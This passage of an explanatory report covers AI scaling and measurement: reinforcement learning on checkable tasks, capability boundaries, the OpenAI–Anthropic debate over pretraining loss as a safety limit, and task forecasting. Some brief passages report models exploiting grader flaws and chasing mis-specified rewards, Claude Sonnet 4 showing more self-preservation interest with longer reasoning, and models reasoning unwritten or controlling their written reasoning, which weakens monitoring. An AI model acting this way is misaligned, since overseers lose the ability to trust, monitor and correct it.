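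In a more artificial experiment, the team trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they improved faster at finding the right direction than at following it consistently.

Running a model repeatedly makes random errors easier to correct. Averaging E answers from o4-mini cut the variance to about 1/E of its original value and left the bias unchanged. Averaging works for exam questions but often not for an agent that has already deleted a file or sent a message.

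Hägele and colleagues conclude that future systems are more likely to fail erratically than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Their results only weakly support this for the goals that most worry safety researchers. Exam questions and software tests have known right answers, and the team believes the training objective for them matched what people wanted. If developers reward the wrong thing, a better model will pursue it more consistently, and the team expects this kind of bias to dominate as other errors shrink.

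## Does reinforcement learning change which tasks stall?

DeepMind's larger Gopher models did little better than its smaller ones at mathematics and logic in 2021. These are now among the areas where language models do best. Models have also grown since then, but most of the improvement probably came from changes in post-training. Developers now use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and they train models to reason at length before answering.

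The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% when the test came out in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had managed, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% for the model.

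Leaked answers can't explain all of Astra's 97.6% score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 problems. Epoch AI kept the other 20 private and later removed seven of the 48, so at least 13 private problems remain. Astra solved 40 of the remaining 41 problems, including at least 12 that OpenAI had not seen.

An internal version of OpenAI's model Astra has also solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost customers about $2,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. OpenAI tried other major problems without success.

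### Learning from answers a program can check

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, say 16. A program checks each final answer against the known one, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward, and makes solutions with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. If 4 of the 16 pass, each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25.

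If all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, each attempt scores zero relative to the group average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model solves the problem with probability p, the chance of getting at least one pass and one failure is 1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16.

| Success rate before training | Chance that a group of 16 is useful |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
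| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |

So scale still matters, because pretraining has to raise the success rate enough for the model to earn rewards. But a task can look stalled when the model is nearly ready for reinforcement learning on it. A model that solves 1% of problems scores close to zero on a benchmark, yet it can learn from about one group of attempts in seven.

The reward depends only on the final answer, so training strengthens any habit that makes a right answer more likely, such as splitting a problem into steps or checking a result. Longer reasoning also gives the model more computation per problem, since every new token takes another pass through the network. This helps when the answer follows from things the model already knows, but Li's comparison of models with and without reasoning showed that it helps little when the model doesn't know a necessary fact.

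A checker is useful after training too, because it can pick out the correct answer from several attempts. Extra attempts help less than they would if they were independent, because they tend to fail on the same tasks. On SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and, OpenAI reports, 68.7% within four. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, a model would solve a share 1 − (1 − p)^k of tasks within k attempts, which gives 96% here. Sol's successor, Astra, solved 88.0% in one attempt, a much larger gain than Sol got from three extra attempts.

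No such program exists for a legal brief or a logo. Developers can pay people to compare the results or train another model to grade them, but people are slow, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the grading model's flaws. Tasks that a program can check therefore allow more training with a more accurate reward.

### What a given amount of pretraining can reach

If post-training makes this much difference, pretraining computation can't determine a model's score, but it might still limit how high post-training can raise it. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Hanlin Zhang and colleagues estimated that limit from about 7,000 checkpoints (saved versions of models) dating from 2022 to 2026. Around 5,000 already had published scores, mostly on a public leaderboard for open-weight models, and the team tested the rest. Many of the checkpoints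 share a base model and differ only in post-training.

For each of six benchmarks, the team fitted a capability boundary, the score that only 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pretraining computation C:

boundary = y₀ + L × σ(a + β log₁₀ C)

Here σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1, y₀ is the boundary at very low computation, L is the most it can rise, a shifts the curve sideways, and β sets its steepness. The team did not allow β to be negative, so the boundary can't fall as computation grows.

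The fitting rule adds 0.98 to the total penalty for a model one point above the curve but only 0.02 for a model one point below, so about 2% of models end up above the curve. Fitting the highest scores instead would have given too much weight to outliers. For example, one model built on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on the hardest level of MATH, while the next best model with the same base scored 8%.

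| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOPs | Gain from post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check | 83% | Large |
| MATH, level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | Large |
| BBH | Difficult tasks from BIG-bench | 70% | Small |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 56% | Small |
| MuSR | Reasoning about short stories | 54% | Small |
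| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Small |

Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro and far below it on MATH and IFEval. On MuSR, larger base models had no clear advantage over smaller ones, but larger post-trained models could reach higher scores than smaller ones. Performance on MuSR therefore seems to stall with size until models are post-trained.

To see whether the boundaries last, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each period and tested it on the next. Coverage error is the share of new models at or below the old boundary, minus the intended 98%. Among 200 new models with similar amounts of computation, about four should beat the old boundary. If 14 do, coverage is 93% and the error is −5 percentage points, which suggests that the boundary has moved up.

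Coverage error stayed within 2 points on BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR. This is a loose standard, because an error of −2 means twice as many models as intended beat the boundary. The error can never exceed +2, so even a boundary set far too high would pass. The team's other measure, the fitting penalty on new models, was also stable on these four benchmarks.

On MATH, too many new models beat the old boundary, mainly in the earliest comparison. IFEval showed the same pattern more weakly. In a later check of models released up to March 2026, the old boundaries still held on most tasks, and MATH was again the main exception. Its boundary rose mostly at high levels of computation, and the new model families included several unusually strong models.

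The contrast between the two groups of benchmarks may also come from how the leaderboard tests models. Its software lets a model write out its answer only on MATH and IFEval. On the other four benchmarks, it compares the probabilities of the listed options, so the model can't reason first. The stable boundaries therefore can't show that reinforcement learning with long reasoning fails to help on those tasks. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, and reasoning very likely contributed to that score. For pure factual recall, Li's paired comparison is better evidence because it did let models reason.

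The study also doesn't separate reinforcement learning from other post-training. It compares individual base models with the top 2% of a large group of post-trained models, so luck and selection would produce some gap on every task. But luck and selection don't as easily explain why the gap is much larger on two of the six tasks.

Model size still matters in mathematics. If the team's separate model of size and release date uses natural logarithms, going from 13 billion to 130 billion parameters would raise the best recent scores from 94% to about 99% on MATH and from 52% to about 76% on MMLU-Pro. The gain in points is smaller on MATH only because scores there are already close to 100%. In log-odds, the fitted effect of size is larger on MATH than on MMLU-Pro.

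The rise in mathematics performance could be due to test problems leaking into the training data. The team looked for this in 90 models by comparing their scores on the AIME 2025 competition with their scores on an older set of problems. Models released after the competition did slightly better on it than expected, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This comparison can't detect leaks of the older problems, which could have been in every model's training data. Solutions to open problems are stronger evidence of real progress.

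### Checkable and open-ended work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures work that is much harder to check. AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and their score is the share of results that people judge at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

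| | First best score | Latest best score | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 6.6 |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | 3.3 |

In a little over a year, scores rose from very low to nearly perfect on mathematics, but to less than 50% on freelance work. One model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% on the mathematics test but about 21% on the freelance projects in Anthropic's comparison.

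Changes to FrontierMath's questions explain little of the rise in its scores. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Even if the best model of July 2025 had solved all 12 flawed problems and been marked wrong because of errors in the answer keys, it would have scored at most about 37% on the new version.

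Still, two benchmarks can't establish that checkability causes the gap. Freelance projects also take longer, use more software and often require judging images or layout, a known weakness of models. The rise in log-odds also depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty, since scores climb faster when all the questions are about equally hard. And open-ended work has not stalled, because the share of acceptable projects grew more than sixteenfold. The comparison does show that a near-perfect score in mathematics is a poor guide to how much paid work a model can do.

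Some checkable tasks remain very hard. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests models on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, which checks every step of the proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none.

OpenAI's comparison of Astra with its predecessor is mixed as well.

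| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out a program's logic without its source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| ExploitGym | Turn known software flaws into working attacks | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| DeepSWE | Complete software engineering tasks | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| AutomationBench | Automate professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| HealthBench Professional | Answer health questions, with a model as grader | 60.5% | 63.4% |

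The score that depends on a grading model rose little, as expected from the argument about rewards. But the score on DeepSWE also rose little, even though tests can check the code, while the score on AutomationBench more than doubled. Developers also choose where to put their effort. Mathematics and software engineering both have plenty of checkable problems, but Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics and scored 164 on the one for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

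Tasks that suit this training also suit benchmarks, so published scores overrepresent them. Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in real workplaces the goal may change halfway through a task, and people may disagree about whether the result is any good. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, acknowledges this limit in its widely cited measure of the length of software tasks that models can complete. In a passage quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, it says that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and to reduce the need for value judgments. METR (2026) adds that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration.

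METR also limited its November 2026 estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress to well-specified tasks. After reviewing internal data, METR concluded that the company was improving its models on these tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

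The estimate relies partly on an index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before. METR says the acceleration could be smaller than it appears, partly because the index focuses on verifiable tasks, and is less certain about the effect on broader, less well-specified work. It also says the error could run the other way, because the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. So a doubling on well-specified tasks doesn't imply either a doubling or a stall on other work.

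### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning doesn't help on every task, even when the answer is easy to check. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer, an effect they call inverse scaling in test-time compute.

In one task, a model has to count a few objects while ignoring irrelevant details. For example, it is given an apple and an orange, told there is a 61% probability that the apple is a Red Delicious, and asked how many fruits there are, which is two. With more reasoning, Claude models became more likely to use the irrelevant number in their answer. OpenAI's o-series models were less affected by such distractions, but when a problem looked familiar, they tended to apply its usual solution even where it didn't fit.

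Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Models first made the sensible assumption that hours of study matter most, but shifted toward less informative features as they reasoned for longer. Giving them solved examples largely corrected this. On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, all the models had trouble staying focused as their reasoning grew longer. Claude Sonnet 4 also expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned for longer.

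Extra reasoning steps can make errors more likely. If each step has a 1% chance of sending the reasoning off course, with no recovery, only 37% of attempts are still on course after 100 steps. That risk is worth taking for a hard proof, which may need 100 steps, but not for counting two fruits, which needs one. Reinforcement learning on hard problems could therefore teach a model to take many steps even on easy problems, where they do harm, although these experiments didn't test whether the training caused the failures.

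The team chose these tasks to expose the problem, so they don't show how common it is. The models date from 2025, and there is little evidence on newer ones. Humanity's Sixth Sense found only that longer reasoning did not help, which is a weaker result than finding that it hurt. Developers' tables can also hide the effect. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, so if Astra did worse on some task when it reasoned for longer, the table would not show it.

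## Can one number stand for a model's ability?

A model's scores can differ widely between tasks, but developers want a single number for comparing models. In late 2026, OpenAI proposed using such a number to decide when to stop making models stronger. The two main candidates are pretraining loss and an index that combines many benchmark scores.

### When equal loss means equal ability

The best evidence that loss can stand for a model's ability comes from models trained on the same text. In 2022, Mengzhou Xia and colleagues compared copies of OPT models saved during training, with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. Models of different sizes that had reached the same perplexity, which is calculated from loss, did about equally well on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench. Perplexity predicted the models' behavior better than size or training computation did.

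In 2025 Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing a model's pretraining data shifts the relationship between its loss on one collection of text and its loss on other text and test questions. Changing the model's size, tokenizer or training settings usually had little effect on that relationship. Even replacing the Transformer with Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token, made little difference.

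The mixture-of-experts models described in an earlier section are an exception, since they stored more facts than dense models with the same loss. Equal loss therefore implies similar abilities only when the models are alike in other ways. These studies also tested models before any post-training.

### OpenAI's case for loss

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, made the case for loss, which he calls log-perplexity, and published figures for the company's models back to GPT-3.5. He argues that pretraining creates a model's underlying abilities, which are hard to predict, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring them out.

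GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use written reasoning productively, which led OpenAI to develop its reasoning models. OpenAI gave its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before one, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results. Pachocki adds that benchmarks become less informative as models improve. GPT-4 had nearly mastered the ones that suited GPT-3, but he expects loss to stay informative.

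He expects more transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He therefore proposes common limits, with developers committing not to go below an agreed loss until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. The limits would also draw on other measurements. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* (2026) notes that he gave no first limit or date.

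Pachocki identified these thresholds only after the abilities had appeared, and he says nobody could have known in advance that they would appear there. Developers can take a falling loss as a sign to expect something new, but they can't tell from it what to test for. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* also points out that almost everything about these models improved over time, so the lower loss may explain less of the mathematical results than the timing suggests.

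### What the loss figures measure

Pachocki himself lists four drawbacks of using loss as the measure. Developers use different test texts and training data, loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, it doesn't reflect advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss on the test text.

The unknown floor makes it hard to judge the size of an improvement. Between GPT-4 and the model that began solving open problems, the loss fell by 0.15. That is 48% of the loss that training could still remove after GPT-4 if the floor is 0.60, but only 25% if it is 0.30.

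The test text also matters because it is OpenAI's own code. With natural logarithms, the three losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1, far below the 8 to 13 in the first section's example, mainly because code is more predictable than ordinary prose. Pachocki concedes that predicting code is a poor measure of general ability for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they trained on. It may also be a poor measure for newer models, since in experiments by Roberts and colleagues, loss on code tracked programming skill but didn't reflect factual knowledge well.

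Comparisons can also go wrong when models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models read the same 1,000-byte file.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Total loss | 200 | 190 |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.274 |

Model B has the higher loss per token but predicts the file better. Bits per byte corrects for this by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes and by ln 2. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the new tokenizer the company introduced with GPT-4o.

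Companies can avoid the problem by sharing a tokenizer and a test text. Microsoft did this with OpenAI's permission and reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. That makes the two base models comparable on OpenAI's code, though not necessarily on other text.

### Equal loss, very different scores

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. The Chinese-language article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) gives his figures. The last column is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

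| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three successive Claude models show the same thing. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's test, but their AECI scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5. (Anthropic's losses are on a different scale from OpenAI's, so the two sets of numbers can't be compared.)

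This doesn't contradict Xia and colleagues, whose models had no post-training. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the fairest pair to compare in the table because neither is a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss scored higher. Loss may still be a good guide to a base model's ability, but a poor guide to the ability of the product a developer builds from it.

Among recent Claude models, loss and the index agree much better.

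| Model | Loss on Anthropic's test | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

In 20 of the 21 pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. In the remaining pair, Opus 5.5 scores higher than the August internal model despite having a higher loss. Improvements in post-training over the same months may explain part of this agreement. Still, for models that one company built within half a year, loss gives nearly the same ranking as the index.

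### A sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

Loss and ability can also appear to improve at different speeds. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. OpenAI's latest internal model has a loss of 0.732. The company would reach 0.70 in under three months at the newer rate, or in almost a year and a half at the older one.

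The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no comparable acceleration in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on December 5 that this may be because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts each token without first writing out any reasoning, while many benchmark scores also depend on how much the model gains from writing it out.

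This could explain both periods. By Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when most of the progress came from reasoning and post-training. If pretraining then accounted for more of the progress in 2026, loss would fall much faster without a matching speedup in the index. But this is only a hypothesis, and METR says the note was reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research. The philosopher Toby Ord has also raised the concern that the faster fall in loss might be partly a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI's held-out sample is small.

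### What would happen if loss became a limit?

Kaplan also objects that developers could easily distort the measure. Under a limit, they would want the loss to look worse than it should. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. None of these has to weaken the final product, because reinforcement learning comes afterward and customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. To lower a benchmark index, a company would have to sell a worse model or misreport its results, which auditors could more easily detect.

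The third objection is that limiting only pretraining would push companies toward smaller base models and more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in the rewards of even one can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what its developers want. Kaplan thinks stronger base models may generalize better from alignment training. His main evidence, which he treats as preliminary, is the falling misalignment scores described in an earlier section.

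OpenAI worries that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. OpenAI found that models with lower loss could complete more tasks without written reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan accepts that this is happening, but replies that the models used to detect misbehavior can improve too, and he thinks unrestricted reinforcement learning is the greater risk. Neither company has published an experiment that compares the two routes at equal ability, so this part of the dispute rests on judgment.

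Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with several other measures:

- an index of ability after post-training
- tests of whether models can evade monitoring
- estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people remain involved
- outside evaluators who work inside the company
- a waiting period before a company uses a new model for research on more capable ones.

Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, whereas an index applies only to a model that already exists. An index can also understate a model's ability if testers use poor prompts or give the model too little time to reason. Kaplan's evidence rules out loss as the only limit, but it doesn't remove the need for a measure that works this early. He also considers loss a better guide to ability than training computation, which several AI laws use to define frontier models.

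### Finding the main direction in a table of scores

The second candidate is a weighted sum of benchmark scores. Principal component analysis sets the weights so that models differ as much as possible on the sum, as in Ren and colleagues' capability score. In a simple example, four models are scored on two tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 35 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 35 |
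| C | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 55 |

The scores on each test have a variance of 125, so the total variance is 250. The first principal component is (mathematics + coding) / √2, which has a variance of 200. It therefore explains 80% of the variation and separates the two weaker models from the two stronger ones. The other 20% lies in the difference between the two scores. The first component gives A and B the same value, although one is better at coding and the other at mathematics.

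In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues applied this method to standard benchmark scores from dozens of publicly available models. The first component explained about 80% of the variation, and the first three together about 97%. Within a family of models, these components rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation, but families differed in how much computation they needed to reach the same level. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues use the first component as an intermediate step in predicting how well models perform as agents in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025).

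The result depends on which tests go into the table. If the example included a second mathematics test with identical scores, the first component would give mathematics more weight and rank B above A. The share of variation it explains would rise from 80% to 83%, although the extra test adds no new information. A high percentage can therefore mean that the tests resemble one another, not that a model has only one important ability.

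### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis works best when every model has taken every test, which is rarely true of models released years apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Ho and colleagues' work underlies, uses item response theory instead. Psychologists developed this method to compare people who had answered different questions. In Epoch AI's version,

score = σ(α(C − D))

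Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with ability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose α is 1 for both of the tests below, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

| | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | not taken | 0 |
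| Model 2 | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Model 3 | not taken | 73% | 4 |

Model 2's score of 88% on the easy test has log-odds of 2, so its ability is 2. Its score of 27% on the hard test has log-odds of −1, so that test's difficulty is 3. Model 3's log-odds on the hard test are 1, so its ability is 4. Models 1 and 3 have no test in common, but Model 2's scores on both tests put them on the same scale. The formula also predicts that Model 3 would score 98% on the easy test and Model 1 would score 5% on the hard one.

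For one analysis, Epoch AI rescaled test scores to account for guessing and for tests on which even a perfect model can't reach 100%. If guessing gives 25% and the highest possible score is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes (60 − 25) / (95 − 25), or 50%.

The units of the index are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, with an uncertainty interval from 159.0 to 164.9, and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with an interval that starts at 159.3. These intervals overlap too much to tell which model is better. The formula assumes that each additional point multiplies the odds of success on any one benchmark by the same factor, but a ten-point gain may not have the same practical value at 120 as at 160.

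The choice of benchmarks affects this index too. Anthropic's version combines internal and external tests, according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It gives Fable 5 a score of 169.9, about seven points higher than Epoch AI's version does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic includes more coding and agent tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch AI's index depends more on mathematics.

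Even the overall pace of progress can depend on which tests are used to measure it. Epoch AI's main index sped up in 2024, but an index Epoch fitted to WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration.

An index that gives each model a single ability value can represent large differences in difficulty between tests. A model can score 98% in mathematics and 20% on freelance projects because the projects are harder. But if one model has a higher C than another, the formula predicts a higher score for it on every benchmark. The formula therefore can't represent results like those of GPT-6 Astra, which led Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

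### From benchmarks to individual tasks

A benchmark score is an average over tasks, which hides much of the unevenness between them. In the 2026 Harbor study, a single component explained 67% of the variance between benchmarks but only 32% of the variance between individual tasks.

Some of that gap is a simple effect of averaging. Suppose general ability accounts for 32% of the variation on each task, and everything else is independent from task to task. The average of m tasks then has a general share of

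0.32 / (0.32 + 0.68/m)

This gives 65% for four tasks and 96% for 50. Benchmarks usually contain many more than four tasks, so under this simple model general ability should explain well over 67% of the variation between them. The lower figure of 67% suggests that tasks in the same benchmark share something else, such as a subject, a set of tools or an answer format, which some models handle better than others.

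If the relationship is linear, the two percentages imply that knowing a model's general score cuts the typical error in predicting its result by about 43% for a benchmark but only about 18% for a single task. A company can use an index to choose a few models to try, but it still needs to test them on its own work.

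## How well can performance on a given task be forecast?

To forecast a large model's score on a task before training it, developers usually fit curves to small models' scores on that task. Published forecast errors range from under one percentage point to about 16. They tend to be small when the training recipe stays fixed and current models have already begun to solve the task. An index of general ability is only a rough guide to performance on a single task, and developers can't calculate it for a model that doesn't exist yet.

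### From computation to answer loss to accuracy

The Apple team's law goes directly from computation to score. A more common method has two stages. The first predicts the answer loss, which is the average of −ln p over the tokens of the correct answer after the model has read the question. The second converts answer loss into accuracy. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, use these formulas:

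answer loss = E + A × (C / 10^18)^(−α)

centered score = 1 / (1 + e^(s × answer loss − b))

C is the training computation in FLOPs, and E, A, α, s and b are constants fitted for each task. The centered score is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect result.

Suppose small models' results on a four-option test give E = 0.40, A = 1.20, α = 0.15, s = 5 and b = 5.

| Training FLOPs | Answer loss | Centered score | Accuracy |
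|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.60 | 0.05 | 29% |
| 10^19 | 1.25 | 0.22 | 42% |
| 10^20 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 10^21 (forecast) | 0.83 | 0.70 | 78% |

A forecaster would measure the first three rows, fit both curves and calculate the fourth. Errors in the first stage carry over into the second. If the large model's answer loss turned out 0.05 higher than predicted, its accuracy would be about 74%.

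Predicting answer loss first helps because it can improve while accuracy is still at chance, so even very small models help to fit the first curve, from training compute to answer loss. The second curve, from answer loss to accuracy, needs some models that score above chance. When Meta forecast the score of its largest Llama 3 model on ARC-Challenge in 2024, it fitted the first curve to models trained with at most 10^22 FLOPs. For the second curve, it added older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute. The largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs to train, and Meta reported that the forecast was only slightly too low.

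Also in 2024, Akshita Bhagia and colleagues built "model ladders", which are series of small models trained only to make such forecasts. The first stage of their method treats parameter count and token count as separate inputs, so it also works for models trained on far more text than the compute-optimal amount. Training the ladder took about 1% as much computation as training the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four multiple-choice tasks, the forecasts for both targets were within 2 points. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points, and scores often varied more between neighboring checkpoints than they did on the first four.

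Both stages can fail. The answer loss doesn't include the probabilities of the wrong options, which also determine accuracy on a multiple-choice test. The second curve also has to stay the same for the larger model, but a change in training data can shift it.

### GPT-4 on HumanEval

OpenAI made the best-known early forecast of a task score while it was training GPT-4. The test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the tests, and OpenAI fitted

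−average of ln(pass rate) = A / C^k

to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It recorded its predictions before training finished, and GPT-4's result fell very close to the curve in the published chart.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and showed only the third easiest group in that chart. It reported that its predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method also requires every model in the fit to solve each problem at least occasionally, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined.

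The predicted quantity is also an average of the logarithms of pass rates, whereas the usual benchmark score is an average of the pass rates themselves. If a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10%, its average pass rate is 50%, but the average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of only 30% because it gives more weight to the hard problem. OpenAI's successful forecast shows that repeated attempts at each problem can reveal a regular trend across a thousandfold increase in computation, at least on problems that small models sometimes solve.

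### Forecasting from the predictable tasks

Chen and colleagues' forecast, from September 2026, was more accurate than most. They wanted to match the estimated score of the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on CORE, an average of centered scores over 22 tasks. Using formulas fitted to 15 smaller runs, they chose a 7.4-billion-parameter model that gains extra layers partway through training, and predicted that it would score 0.3837. The model, trained with about eight times the computation of the largest of those runs, scored 0.3865.

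The run's loss on held-out web text was 0.03 lower than predicted, while its answer loss was within 0.002 of the forecast. In this case, predicting the answer loss directly was safer than predicting it from the web-text loss.

The forecast used only the 17 of 22 tasks on which the team's standard models scored at least two points above chance and improved fairly consistently with more training. BoolQ and CommonsenseQA, which were also problematic in the 46-task study, were among the five excluded tasks. The team averaged the 17 predicted scores and multiplied the result by 0.869 to estimate the average for all 22. This assumes that scores on the excluded tasks average about 42% of those on the others. The assumption worked here, but the method cannot predict any of the five separately, and errors on the other 17 could cancel out in the average.

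In 2025 Chengyin Xu and colleagues at ByteDance applied the same idea to individual questions. They grouped questions by how small models' scores changed with scale, and set aside groups with no regular improvement. They then extrapolated the scores for the remaining groups and used a second fitted curve to convert the result into a score for the whole benchmark. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the average error over eight benchmarks was 1.36 points.

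Only 39% of tasks were found to follow a simple line, but a forecaster can select predictable tasks or questions and use them to predict a total without predicting all of its parts. But the parts left out may start to improve at scales just beyond those of the fitted models, which would make the conversion factor too low.

### Predictors without a fixed curve

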